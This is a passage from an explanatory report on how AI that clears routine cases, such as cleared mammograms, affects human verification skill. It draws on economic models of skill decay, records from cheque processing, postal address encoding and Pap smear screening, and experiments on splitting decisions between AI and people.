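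Catalini and colleagues expect the supply of people who can verify AI output to shrink as the need for them grows. They describe a "missing junior loop", in which automating entry-level jobs now leaves fewer people able to verify later, because expertise comes from routine work. They also describe a "codifier's curse", in which experienced people turn what they know into training data for the systems that replace them. For example, a radiologist's reading of a mammogram that the AI deferred could help train the next version to clear similar ones. Firms may also find it profitable to use AI that nobody verifies, because they keep the savings while other people bear part of the risk.

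This argument assumes that AI can't greatly speed up verification. Catalini and colleagues consider using AI to check AI, but expect the two systems to share blind spots, which would create false confidence. That is plausible for similar systems, but the overlap has to be measured in each case. The argument also assumes that expertise comes mainly from routine work, but the remedy they propose, "synthetic practice" with AI-driven exercises, weakens that assumption. If such exercises shorten the path to mastery as much as they hope, a profession could lose many of its junior tasks and still produce experts. Whether the missing junior loop occurs would then depend on someone paying for the exercises.

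Catalini and colleagues say that AI's early successes came in areas such as chat and images, where a person can judge the output in seconds. But a person can confirm that a cleared mammogram is normal only by reading it, which is the work the AI was meant to save. In the invented programme, checking all 6,000 cleared examinations would cancel the entire saving in reading. The programme saves money only by leaving most of the AI's decisions unverified, whatever the AI costs.

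### Why a better checker can leave people less skilled

An organisation can also lose expertise it already has. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) shows that this can happen even when managers foresee the loss and bear the full cost of every mistake. In the paper's model, people check an organisation's work for a particular kind of error with the help of an automated checker, which sometimes becomes unavailable.

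The model measures evidence with a quantity called d′ ("d-prime") from signal detection theory. Each case gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. The impressions vary, but cases with an error look more suspicious on average, and d′ is the gap between the two averages in standard deviations. Test results give its value:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645. A reviewer who detects half of the errors with 5% false alarms therefore has a d′ of 1.645. If sources of evidence are independent, the squares of their d′ values add up:

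d′² = baseline + skill + checker

The baseline is what people without the special training would notice. In Gan and Gan's numerical illustration it is 0.25, and with that alone people detect only 12.6% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate. Their formula can also be used to calculate how much a given amount of skill adds alongside different checkers. The table uses 2.46 units, an amount one of their organisations keeps.

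| Checker (its own d′²) | Errors detected without skill | Errors detected with 2.46 units of skill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 50.0% |
| Less informative (2.25) | 47% | 72% |
| Intermediate (6.25) | 82% | 91% |
| More informative (16) | 99.1% | 99.6% |

The same skill adds 37 percentage points without a checker and half a point with the best one. An organisation with an excellent checker therefore gains little from its people's skill on an ordinary day.

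In the illustration, people lose 15% of the skill each period unless they renew it through practice or separate training. Practice requires leaving some routine work to people, which gives up part of the saving from automation. Training is cheap in small amounts but gets more expensive as the amount increases. The organisation chooses the amount of each that minimises their total cost plus the expected harm from missed errors. The checker is unavailable for a fifth of the time, in interruptions averaging about eight periods.

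Gan and Gan calculate how much skill three otherwise identical organisations keep after a long spell with a working checker, and what happens when the checker then fails:

| | Less informative checker | Intermediate checker | More informative checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Skill kept | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
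| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| One period later | 75.6% | 56.7% | 36.2% |
| Five periods later | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| Ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker gives up routine practice altogether and pays for a little training. It detects nearly every error until the checker fails, and then misses almost four in five. It starts rebuilding at once, and within ten periods the gap between it and the organisation with the weakest checker shrinks from more than 53 points to about six.

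Gan and Gan chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from any workplace, so the 21.5% is not a forecast. It also comes from the worst moment in the simulation. Across all the simulated interruptions, the organisation with the best checker detects an average of about 28% of errors in the first period.

Giving up the skill still costs this organisation less than keeping it. Over a long run of good and bad periods, it misses 8.8% of errors, while the organisation with the weakest checker misses 15.0%. During interruptions, however, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker. An organisation that bears only part of the harm from errors keeps even less skill. In screening, for example, the women bear much of the harm from a missed cancer. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm keeps 0.57 units of skill,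 compared with 2.46 if it bears all of the harm, and detects 23% of errors when the checker fails, compared with 50%.

The value of skill depends on how long each failure tends to last, as well as on the total time lost. Suppose the intermediate checker is again unavailable for 20% of the time. If failures occur at random each period, an interruption in one period does not change the chance of one in the next, and a first unit of skill is worth 2.46 whether or not the checker is working. If failures tend to last, as in the illustration, that unit is worth 1.98 while the checker works and 4.38 once it has failed. The organisation then has a strong reason to rebuild skill during an interruption but less reason to hold it beforehand. A supplier's promise of 80% availability is therefore a poor guide to how ready the staff will be.

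### How much skill to hold in reserve

Suppose an organisation must detect errors at some minimum rate even when the checker is down, and that this takes one unit of skill. People lose 10% of their skill each period, and training that starts when the checker fails begins to help four periods later. If the organisation has exactly one unit at the start, it has 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 units in the next three periods and falls short in all of them. To have one unit left in the last of those periods, it needs to start with

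1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

units, or 37% more than the task requires. In general, Gan and Gan give the starting stock as

required skill / q^(L − 1)

where q is the share of skill that survives each period and L is the number of periods before new training helps. The reserve grows quickly with the delay. At the same 10% loss, a ten-period delay would require a starting stock of 2.58.

Training that is already under way reduces the reserve of skill a profession needs. If trainees add 0.1 units of skill in each of the three periods, they exactly replace what is lost, and a starting stock of one unit is enough. A profession with a missing junior loop has no trainees on the way, so it would need a larger reserve and have fewer people from whom to build it. The reserve can also be smaller if manual work during the interruption quickly restores people's skill, or if the interruption ends early.

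When Vara's software returns a screening site to full reading, the site relies on a reserve of this kind. If it has exactly enough skilled readers on the first day, it could fall short before replacements qualify. However, the calculation covers only failures that someone has noticed. The AI in the Swiss study, for example, missed cancers on one make of mammography machine. An interruption, as Gan and Gan use the term, begins when someone discovers such a problem.

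An organisation that only minimises its expected costs may keep a reserve below the minimum, because serious interruptions are rare and add little to the average cost. Gan and Gan calculate the cost of a rule that people must always be able to detect at least half of the errors on their own. With the two weaker checkers, the rule costs nothing because those organisations already keep enough skill. With the best checker, it adds about 15% to the organisation's costs, but the total is still far lower than with the other checkers, so the savings could cover the cost of the rule.

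People can also make up for missing skill by accepting more false alarms. In the illustration, letting the false-alarm rate rise from 5% to 20% during an interruption raises detection with the best checker's organisation from 21.5% to 50.6%. In screening, that would mean recalling about one healthy woman in five for further tests, several times the rate at the two London services. A programme could hardly keep this up for long. It could postpone some appointments or bring in another AI that did not fail for the same reason as the first.

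To use any of these formulas, an organisation must know how skilled its people are without the AI. Gan and Gan propose testing them on new cases with known answers, some with planted errors, and repeating the test over time to estimate how fast skill declines. This takes many cases. A test with 100 errors and 100 sound cases could distinguish the intermediate organisation's staff from staff who can detect 90% of errors, but would not reliably reveal one period's loss of skill. A screening programme that tested each reader on a few dozen mammograms a year could miss a slow decline for several years.

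### Where the result fails

A better checker makes human skill less valuable only if each extra piece of evidence helps less than the one before. This condition may not hold when the limit on false alarms is very strict. Suppose reviewers may raise false alarms on only 1% of sound cases. With little evidence, almost no case looks suspicious enough to report. The first unit of evidence, measured as d′², raises the detection rate by about eight points, from 1% to 9%, while the third raises it by more than nine, from 18% to nearly 28%. In that range, a somewhat better checker makes human skill more valuable, because the two together make more errors look suspicious enough to report.

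According to Gan and Gan, this exception can't arise when the permitted false-alarm rate is above 2.28%. Below that rate, a better checker still reduces investment in skill if it detects at least half of the errors using only the baseline evidence. The exception is therefore limited to weak checkers under strict limits on false alarms, and an AI good enough to clear mammograms without a radiologist is unlikely to be one of them.

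Tools that make expertise more valuable are a more serious exception. The model adds the checker's evidence to the person's, so everyone gets the same benefit from the checker. But an AI might mark a region that is useful only to an experienced radiologist, who can tell a tumour from an overlapping fold of tissue. Skill and AI would then reinforce each other, and better AI could give a hospital more reason to train its staff. Gan and Gan suggest measuring d′² with and without the checker for people of different ability. If the checker adds more for more able people, the result may not hold.

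The evidence for the mechanism is still indirect. Studies found that airline pilots and doctors doing colonoscopies performed worse unaided after using automation routinely, but Gan and Gan acknowledge that these studies don't show whether people lost skill for the reason in their model.

### Skill that matters only when the AI fails

Other economists also treat skill as an investment against failure, but in their models it is useful only once the AI has failed. Gan and Gan describe two such models from 2026. In one, by Singh, Ghosh and Dai, a firm gives up some current output to keep workers engaged, because engagement builds the skill they will need when the AI fails. The model separates an AI's capability, meaning how well it performs when it works, from its reliability. In the other, by Andreas Bauer, experts can signal competence to clients by keeping their fallback skill and accepting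 liability for mistakes.

If people contribute nothing while the AI is working, making it more accurate at those times doesn't by itself reduce the value of their skill, because they are needed just as much when it fails. Gan and Gan's result depends on people also adding evidence while the AI is working, because only then can a more accurate AI take over part of what they contribute.

Confidence-gated automation includes both situations. Radiologists don't see the mammograms the AI clears, so their skill at reading such images has no effect on those women while the AI is running. That skill becomes valuable when the programme has to return to full reading, as in the fallback models. A more accurate AI doesn't change that value, but a more reliable one lowers it by making a return to full reading less likely. Higher coverage makes the skill harder to keep because radiologists get less practice.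 Radiologists use their skill every day on the mammograms the AI defers. If they also see the AI's findings on those mammograms, Gan and Gan's model applies, and better findings can reduce what the programme gains from having excellent readers.

Gan and Gan model a single kind of skill, but they suggest treating distinct skills as separate tasks, each with its own requirement and rate of loss. Reading difficult mammograms and getting quickly through thousands of normal ones may be two such skills. A radiologist who reads only the cases the AI defers still sees mostly healthy women, which may preserve much of the skill needed to read plainly normal images.

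### Can simulation replace the lost practice?

An obvious objection to all these models is that people could learn through simulation instead, and Gan and Gan accept much of it. A skill can be preserved without keeping every task through which people once learned it. They cite a 2011 review of medical education which found that simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training did. However, exercises may not reproduce the full range of cases that people meet in routine work, and hours of attendance don't prove that people have learned the skill.

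Mammography suits simulation unusually well. Screening programmes store their images and later learn which women developed cancer, so they can build exercises from real cases with known outcomes. The exercises can also include far more cancers than a reader would see in a normal week. An insurance firm can reuse old claims in a similar way, but a file can't reproduce a telephone call in which an adjuster notices that a claimant's story has changed.

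In Gan and Gan's illustration, three organisations can replace practice with training on the same terms. The organisation with the weakest checker buys 0.27 units of training per period, the intermediate one buys 0.21, and the one with the best checker buys 0.07, because more training would cost it more than the errors it expects that training to prevent.

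## Records of earlier machines that passed on what they could not read

Most of the economic models assume that machines handle a fixed share of cases, and derive the effects on people from that. In practice, the share changes over time as machines improve and as managers and regulators decide how much to trust them. Since the 1990s, banks, the US Postal Service and cervical screening laboratories have used machines that process the items they can read and pass the rest to people. Their records show how much work was eventually left for people and what kind of job it became.

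### Cheques at a large bank

In *Upstairs, Downstairs*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) studied two departments of "Cabot Bank", their name for one of the 20 largest American banks. The deposit department, on the ground floor, processed 2.8 million cheques a day. Until the mid-1990s, "proof machine operators" did almost all the work on each bundle of cheques. They removed the staples, typed in each amount, compared the total with the deposit slip, and looked for the mistake if the two differed.

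In 1994 the bank began photographing the cheques and using software to read the amounts. By 1999 the software could read about 57% of them. The rest went to fast typists, called keyers, who looked only at the amount in figures. A keyer who was unsure passed the image to a slower colleague, who looked at the whole cheque and compared the figures with the words.

The bank could make the software more or less cautious. The software sometimes rejected amounts it had read correctly, which wasted a keyer's time, and sometimes accepted amounts it had misread, which cost more because somebody had to trace and correct them later. The bank adjusted the software to minimise the total cost, an approach similar to Chow's rule.

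| Job in the deposit department | Staff per million cheques | Hourly pay (1998 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 1988: proof machine operator | 67 | $10.03 |
| 1998: cheque preparer (removes staples) | 16 | $9.51 |
| 1998: keyer | 15 | $10 plus a bonus |
| 1998: image balancer (finds errors in deposits) | 22 | $11.00 |

Staff per million cheques fell by about a fifth, from 67 to 53. The drop was much less than 57% because typing amounts had been only part of the operators' work. The department laid nobody off. It grew from 67 people to 148 because the bank was buying other banks and had nearly three times as many cheques to process.

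Keyers got the cheques with the worst handwriting, so in one sense their cases were harder than the average cheque had been. The best keyers earned $13.50 an hour, more than anyone else in the department's core jobs. But their bonus rewarded fast, accurate typing, which saved the bank from buying more workstations. The bank already needed fewer keyers per million cheques as the software improved, so Autor and colleagues thought one bank official went too far in saying there was "always" a demand for good keyers.

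Upstairs, the exceptions department dealt with the roughly 3% of cheques that needed individual attention, for example because the account was overdrawn or the customer had stopped the payment. Separate groups of clerks handled each type of problem, so three clerks might search for the same piece of paper. After asking the clerks what would help, managers made each of them responsible for every problem on a set of accounts. The number of clerks needed for 65,000 exceptions a day fell from 650 to 530 before the new images were available and to 470 afterwards, so two-thirds of the reduction came from reorganising the work.

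The clerks' new jobs required 80 hours of training, and managers began to recruit college graduates. Average pay rose from $10.64 to $13.50 an hour. The rise may be somewhat exaggerated, because the first figure in the journal article covers only the 80% of staff in lower-grade jobs, while the second seems to cover everyone. A shorter version, the Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), applies both figures to lower-level staff. Almost all of the 180 lost jobs had been held by people with no more than a high-school education, but turnover was high enough for the bank to avoid layoffs here too.

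These cheques had gone upstairs to the exceptions department long before the bank bought the software, and the software's confidence did not determine which ones went. The department is therefore not proof that people get better jobs when machines do the routine work. The software's doubtful cases went to the keyers, whose job was narrower than the one it replaced. Autor and colleagues think broad jobs made sense upstairs because the different problems on one account were connected, whereas typing amounts and removing staples were not. Managers still had to choose broad jobs, and some other banks that introduced cheque images kept their exceptions jobs as narrow as before.

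### Addresses that scanners could not read

The US Postal Service opened its first remote encoding centre in Salt Lake City in 1994. When a sorting machine couldn't read an address, it sent an image to the centre, where a clerk typed in the missing information. A computer then sent a barcode back to the sorting plant, and the letter continued on its way.

Within three years there were 55 centres, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016), and they processed 19 billion images in 1997. The Postal Record (2022), a magazine for letter carriers, reports that there were about 32,000 clerks at one time. Only 20 centres remained by the end of 2002, according to USPS's *Chapter 2*, an account of its operations that year. Only the Salt Lake City centre has been open since 2014.

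| Year | Centres | Staff | Images per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 55 | about 32,000 (peak, year not given) | 19 billion |
| 2015 | 1 | over 1,600 | 2 billion |
| 2022 | 1 | about 870 | about 1.1 billion |
| 2024 | 1 | over 730 | about 0.8 billion |

The last two image totals are daily averages multiplied by 365.

In the 1990s the machines could read fewer than half of the addresses, and by 2024 they could read about 99%, according to USPS's *The Postal Service’s digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024). An increase from 50% to 99% roughly doubles the share the machines read and cuts the share left for people from 50% to 1%. Near the top of the range, even a small improvement makes a large difference to those people, since going from 98% to 99% halves their work.

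Both better scanners and a large drop in handwritten letters contributed to the decline. The clerks would have had even less to do if the Postal Service had not given them new work, including large envelopes, parcels, change-of-address forms and customs declarations. They have also labelled images for AI, a fairly literal case of the "codifier's curse" that Catalini and colleagues describe.

The centre's manager, Barbara Batin, told The Postal Record that the machines handled the easier mail and left images that took "a little more time to decipher". The extra time was small, since clerks average 879 images an hour, or about one every four seconds. They must type at least 32 words a minute, and they take speed and accuracy tests twice a week. Occasionally a case needs some ingenuity. One clerk received an envelope addressed to the yellow house across from the gas station and next to the drugstore,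 and sent it to the local post office in the hope that someone there would recognise the description. But reading bad handwriting is hard for a scanner and fairly easy for most literate adults, so the expertise required, in Autor and Thompson's terms, stayed low even though the clerks got the harder cases.

The accounts offer less evidence about pay. The Salt Lake Tribune mentions a clerk who left a customer service job in 1997 partly because the centre's hourly pay was competitive, but that doesn't show how pay changed afterwards. The accounts are also about the people who stayed, but what happened to the other 31,000 or so matters at least as much for judging how the machines affected the occupation.

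The Postal Service had expected this. The manager of the Wichita centre, which closed in 2013, said everyone had known from the start that technology would eventually make the centres unnecessary. In 1994 the Postal Service expected the first centre to operate for ten years. Most of the 55 centres didn't last that long, since 35 had closed by 2002, but the one in Salt Lake City celebrated its thirtieth anniversary in 2024.

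Batin calls the surviving centre "a single point of failure" because the whole country depends on it. But the mail depends even more on the machines. If the centre's 2.3 million images a day are about 1% of all addresses, the machines read well over 200 million. All 730 employees, each working an eight-hour shift at the average speed, could type about five million a day, which is enough to handle what the scanners leave but far too few to replace the scanners.

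### Pap smears that nobody looked at

A Pap smear is a sample of cells from the cervix, placed on a glass slide. A cytotechnologist, a trained laboratory worker, searches the slide under a microscope for cancer and precancerous changes. In the mid-1990s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed laboratories to use a machine called AutoPap to recheck slides that people had already read as normal. The manufacturer, NeoPath, also wanted AutoPap to read slides first and exclude some from human review. According to Citeline's *In Brief*, an FDA advisory panel rejected this in September 1996, and NeoPath returned with data from about 31,500 slides. The FDA approved the new use in May 1998.

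AutoPap, later renamed FocalPoint, worked much like the AI that now clears mammograms. *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology* (Pantanowitz, Hornish and Goulart, 2009) explains that it scored many small areas of a slide for suspicious cells and groups of cells, then combined the scores into a single number from 0 to 1. Laboratories could report slides below a threshold as normal and archive them without anyone reading them, while people read the rest.

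The approval, FDA's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated* (1998), came with several limits:

- The machine could archive at most 25% of the slides it processed successfully.
- It had to select at least 15% for a second reading by a person.
- Laboratories could not use it on slides they had classed as high-risk.

American laboratories already had to reread a random 10% of the slides their staff had called normal. AutoPap's selection was larger, and it was better targeted because it picked the most suspicious slides. However, only slides that a person had already read were reread, so this safeguard caught human mistakes but could not reveal a mistake among the archived slides.

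Titus (2006), in *How Pap test automation is playing out*, found that Massachusetts General Hospital and the Californian laboratories of the health organisation Kaiser were using the machine, and each archived about a fifth of its slides. Another laboratory would normally have archived 23% to 24%, but the rule about high-risk slides reduced this to about 18%. Many European laboratories archived up to 50%.

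Cytotechnologists were in short supply, and Kaiser's laboratory director called the machine "a godsend" because it reduced the number of slides they had to read. In these laboratories, the machine seems to have made up for people they could not hire. But this is the view of satisfied users, and we can learn little from it about pay or about laboratories that had enough staff.

FocalPoint never dominated the market. Clinica's *TriPath Imaging FDA revelation causes share slide* describes the company then selling it as a distant second to Cytyc. Cytyc's machine directed the cytotechnologist to the 22 most suspicious areas of each slide and did not clear any slides itself. *Validation of AI-assisted ThinPrep® Pap test screening* identifies it as the first machine-learning device that laboratories widely adopted for primary screening. One likely reason for Cytyc's lead is that guidance saved more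 work. Archiving a fifth of the slides saves at most about a fifth of the reading, whereas Pantanowitz and colleagues report that guidance reduced the area people had to examine on a normal slide by about 70%.

*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) compared both kinds of automation with manual reading in a trial of samples collected from 73,266 women in Greater Manchester between 2006 and 2009. Guided reading let staff read 60% to 80% more slides a day, but it detected 8% fewer cases of moderate or severe precancer than manual reading. In most of the missed cases, the machine had displayed the abnormal cells and the person had failed to recognise them. Staff also found guided reading more monotonous.

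The machine did better on the slides it would have archived. These made up 22% of the total but contained only 3.1% of the moderate or severe precancers that the trial detected, so the disease was about seven times rarer in this group than on average. Kitchener and colleagues advised against guided reading but judged archiving very reliable. In July 2011, LabMedica's *Automated Cervical Cancer Screening Technology Identifies "All Clear" Samples* (2011) reported the British supplier's announcement that the National Health Service (NHS) had approved archiving.

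Removing those slides would have changed the cytotechnologists' work very little. They would have read 78% of the slides and seen 97% of the disease, so disease would have been about a quarter more common among the slides they read. In the hypothetical mammography programme that clears 60% of examinations, cancer becomes two and a half times as common among the remaining examinations. The Pap record therefore can't show what happens to readers when a machine removes most of the normal cases.

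Testing for human papillomavirus (HPV) eventually removed far more slides from human reading than FocalPoint had. Most cervical cancer begins with an infection by certain types of HPV, and all four UK screening programmes now test for the virus first. People mainly read slides from the women who test positive. *Digital cytology in cervical screening* (2026), from the IBMS, the professional body for biomedical scientists, cites a model with 479,125 slides a year in England. In 2009–10, England and Wales carried out more than 3.6 million tests. Even allowing for the Welsh tests, the number of slides people read has fallen by more than four-fifths.

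Yet Britain still has too few people to read the slides that remain. IBMS cites a 2024 survey that found 60 vacancies among 426 cytology posts, and a forecast that the vacancy rate could double to 28% within five years as experienced staff retire. In the year to March 2024, 89% of women in England got their results within 14 days, against a target of 98%, and slide reading was an important bottleneck. Experts can remain scarce even as their work declines, because their number can fall just as fast. A profession that everyone expects to keep shrinking may also struggle to attract trainees, though IBMS does not say that this caused the vacancies.

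### How far the remainder shrank

These records mostly show coverage, which can increase because the software gets better or because its owner accepts more errors. The Postal Service's figures don't separate the two causes. Either would have left less mail for the clerks, but only accepting more errors would have increased the amount of misdirected mail.

The FDA's 1998 approval set a legal ceiling of 25% for Pap smears, and the ceiling was the same when Pantanowitz and colleagues described the machine in 2009. Better software could not raise it without a new FDA decision. The 50% in some European laboratories suggests that the American limit reflected a judgement about acceptable risk at least as much as what the machine could do.

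People also changed the material to make it easier for machines to read. Banks had printed account numbers in magnetic ink since the 1950s. Canada Post sent representatives to see the American encoding centres, but decided to require customers to print their addresses instead. Laboratories switched from smearing cells on the slide to suspending them in liquid first, which produced a thinner, more even layer that a computer could analyse more easily. A forecast that considered only improvements in software would have missed these changes and the HPV test.

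The share of mammograms that AI clears in its first few years is therefore a poor guide to the eventual share. That share could rise steadily, as it did for machine-read addresses, or stay under a ceiling for a decade, as it did for American Pap smears. In the meantime, another kind of test could make most mammograms unnecessary.

### Where the comparison with professional judgement breaks down

Keyers were easy to replace because almost anyone who could read and type could learn the job. Even the bank's broader exceptions jobs took only 80 hours of training. If the software had failed, the bank would have needed many more people, but they would not have needed years of experience. In Gan and Gan's model, such an employer needs only a small reserve of skill, because new training helps almost immediately. Cytology and radiology need a much larger reserve.

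Mistakes with cheques were also found quickly. A misread amount usually kept the deposit from balancing, or the customer complained, so the bank could learn what errors cost and adjust the software. A mistake in an archived Pap smear, like one in a cleared mammogram, can go unnoticed until the woman's next test or she becomes ill.

When a keyer compared the figures on a cheque with the words, the answer was nearly always right, so the bank could treat the deferred cheques as solved. Medical readers are less reliable on difficult cases, as the missed abnormalities in the British trial show, so passing a slide to a person doesn't settle it in the same way. Their answers are also less dependable as training data for the next version of the machine.

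Finally, keyers did little besides keying, so their jobs ended when the unread addresses ran out, unless their employer found other images for them to key. Their history is therefore a better guide to the prospects of someone who reads screening images all day than to those of most radiologists, who also do other work.

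## Experiments on dividing decisions between AI and people

Unlike the bank's keyers, people who judge medical images or disputed facts are often wrong, so handing them a case improves accuracy only if they are more likely than the AI to get it right. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) used this comparison to develop a method for choosing which cases an AI should clear, and tested it on 3,501 people.

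### When the AI should decide alone

On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a statement is true, a calibrated AI gives a probability x that the answer is yes. If the AI decides alone, it answers yes when x is above 0.5 and no when x is below, so its chance of being right is max{x, 1 − x}, the larger of x and 1 − x. Agarwal and colleagues write V(x) for the chance that a person gets the case right after seeing x. To get the most correct answers, the AI should decide a case itself if V(x) is below max{x, 1 − x} and defer it to the person if V(x) is above.

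These are values from their experiment, in which people judged whether statements were true:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI's accuracy alone | People's accuracy after seeing the probability | More accurate choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% | Clear |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% | Defer |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% | Clear |

Of 1,000 statements that the AI rates at 0.81, it would get 810 right alone, while people who saw its rating would get about 790 right. Having people decide these cases would take up their time and produce about 20 fewer correct answers. Of 1,000 statements rated at 0.57, people would get 640 right and the AI 570.

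People who made the best use of the AI's probability would never do worse than the AI, because they could always copy its answer. If their accuracy, V(x), is below the AI's, max{x, 1 − x}, they are giving the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement. If people reasoned perfectly, letting the AI decide the cases it is sure of would save time but never improve accuracy.

V is fairly easy to measure. A researcher shows people the AI's probabilities and scores their answers, without needing to know how they reached them. The researcher can then use that curve to predict the accuracy of any way of dividing the cases, provided that V stays the same when the division changes. For example, people who see 0.57 must do equally well whether that is the AI's probability for a single statement or its average for a batch of deferred ones. The method also works when some errors are worse than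 others, as in screening.

### Five ways to check facts

In July 2024, 1,501 American adults each judged whether 30 statements from Wikipedia were true, as about two-thirds of them were. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, estimated the probability that each statement was true, without internet access. Participants could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance to win $20.

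People were right 73.5% of the time, about as often as the AI alone (73.3%), but they did well on different statements. The AI was more accurate when its probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69. People were more accurate between those values, and they were right 62% of the time at 0.5, where the AI can only guess.

Agarwal and colleagues used this curve to predict the results of five policies. They then tested all five on another 2,000 people, who each judged eight statements under each policy.

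| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI clears confident cases, people see its probability for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI clears confident cases, people do not see its probability for the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rounded probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
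| People decide everything without the AI's probability | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. When the AI handled the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest after seeing its view, the score was 2.6 points higher than when people decided everything with the AI's help. It was also 1.6 points higher than the AI's score alone, so people contributed to the result.

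Showing people the AI's probabilities for the uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. This makes sense, because a probability near 0.5 contains little information. When people decided every case, seeing the AI's probabilities added 3.5 points, since they also saw those for the cases it was sure of.

Clearing cases also saved a lot of work. People spent an average of 45 seconds per statement when they decided everything with the AI's help. With clearing, the average over all statements, including the cleared ones, fell to 20 seconds when people saw the AI's view of the deferred cases and 16 seconds when they did not. The 16-second average is lower partly because the best policy without showing the AI's view clears slightly more cases.

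A more complex way of combining the AI's and the person's judgements would have improved accuracy only slightly. Agarwal and colleagues built a statistical model that used both the AI's probability and the person's reported probability for every statement. It was right 75.3% of the time, less than half a percentage point above the best policy they tested.

The largest prediction error came when people worked without the AI's probability and did better than expected, probably because statements the AI is sure about are also slightly easier for people. The effect was small, so on this task the AI's confidence only weakly predicted which statements people would find easy.

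### Too much faith in one's own evidence

People might do worse than a confident AI because they distrust it or because they trust themselves too much. Participants were overconfident, since 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true, and 16% of those they called definitely true were false.

To compare the two explanations, Agarwal and colleagues used the answers people gave without the AI's probability to estimate how good their own evidence was. They then compared the way people combined that evidence with the AI's probability to the way they should have combined it. Perfect reasoning would have raised accuracy by 2.2 points. Correcting only the overconfidence would have raised it by 1.7 points, and correcting only the neglect of the AI would have raised it by 0.1.

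People also put in less effort when the AI seemed sure, which economists call effort crowd-out. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's probability was 1 than when it was 0.5. But for probabilities between 0.25 and 0.75, seeing the AI's assessment reduced that time by only about a second, so crowd-out was weakest on the cases the AI would leave to people. It may be stronger in other jobs. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment with recruiters in which more precise AI assessments reduced effort by nearly 40%. When effort falls that much, giving people less precise information can improve their decisions.

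An operator might try to counter people's reluctance to follow the AI by exaggerating its confidence, for example by displaying 100% whenever the true figure is 75% or more. If people believed the exaggerated figures, predicted accuracy would be 74.7%, nearly as good as letting the AI decide the cases it is confident about. Once they learned what the figures meant, it would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for showing the true figures.

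### Radiologists gave the AI too little weight

An earlier experiment found that professionals also made poor use of an AI's advice, but for a different reason. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first released in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. Measured against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

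Radiologists who saw the AI's probabilities moved their own estimates towards them, but their average accuracy did not improve. The AI's help made their assessments better when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and worse when the AI was uncertain. Radiologists also took about 4% longer with the AI's help. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

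Both experiments estimated how much weight people gave to each source of evidence. The calculation uses odds, so a probability of 80% becomes 4 to 1, or 4. In the simplest case, where yes and no are equally likely beforehand and the two sources are independent, a person's final odds are

(AI's odds)^b × (odds from the person's own evidence)^c

where b and c are the weights, and both should be 1. Suppose the AI gives an 80% chance of yes and the person's own evidence suggests 30%, or odds of 3/7. The correct final odds are 4 × 3/7, or about 1.7, which is a probability of 63%. The estimated weights give different answers:

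| | Weight on the AI (b) | Weight on own evidence (c) | Final probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 1 | 1 | 63% |
| Online fact-checkers | 0.8 | 1.6 | 44% |
| Radiologists | 0.26 | 0.88 | 40% |

Both groups would wrongly answer no. The fact-checkers took the AI's advice into account but greatly overestimated the strength of their own evidence. The radiologists judged their own evidence about right but largely discounted the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may misjudge their own abilities but trust outside advice. Neither experiment tested that explanation, and the two tasks differed in many other ways.

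The radiologists also treated the AI as an independent second opinion, although it had analyzed the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist has noticed a faint shadow, and the AI gives a 40% chance of disease because of the same shadow. The radiologist may count the shadow twice and become more worried, when the 40% estimate should have been reassuring. This mistake explains how the AI's advice can make decisions worse, since giving the advice too little weight would only waste some of its value.

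*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a theoretical version of the result. In its model, people who combine the evidence correctly always add something to the AI. If they ignore the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's, an AI above a certain level of capability does better alone than with a person deciding on its advice. When the overlap is severe, the AI reaches that level as soon as it is better than the person.

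Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, given the cost of radiologists' time. For one common finding, radiologists would handle at most 51% of cases, even if a missed diagnosis were extremely costly, and would decide most of those without seeing the AI's probability. So the radiology results also favour giving each case either to the AI or to a person.

The AI in that study dates from 2019, and other studies have found more benefit from assistance. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which AI assistance cut reading time by 27% and raised sensitivity by a relative 12%. Because assistance can work in some settings, researchers have to make the case for dividing the work separately in each one, as they have begun to do for mammograms in screening trials.

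Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers on the radiology experiment, and the physician Eric Topol drew a general lesson in a July 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*. According to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, they propose three ways to separate the work:

- The AI does the first part of a task, such as gathering the patient's history, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
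- The radiologist interprets the images first, and the AI then drafts the report.
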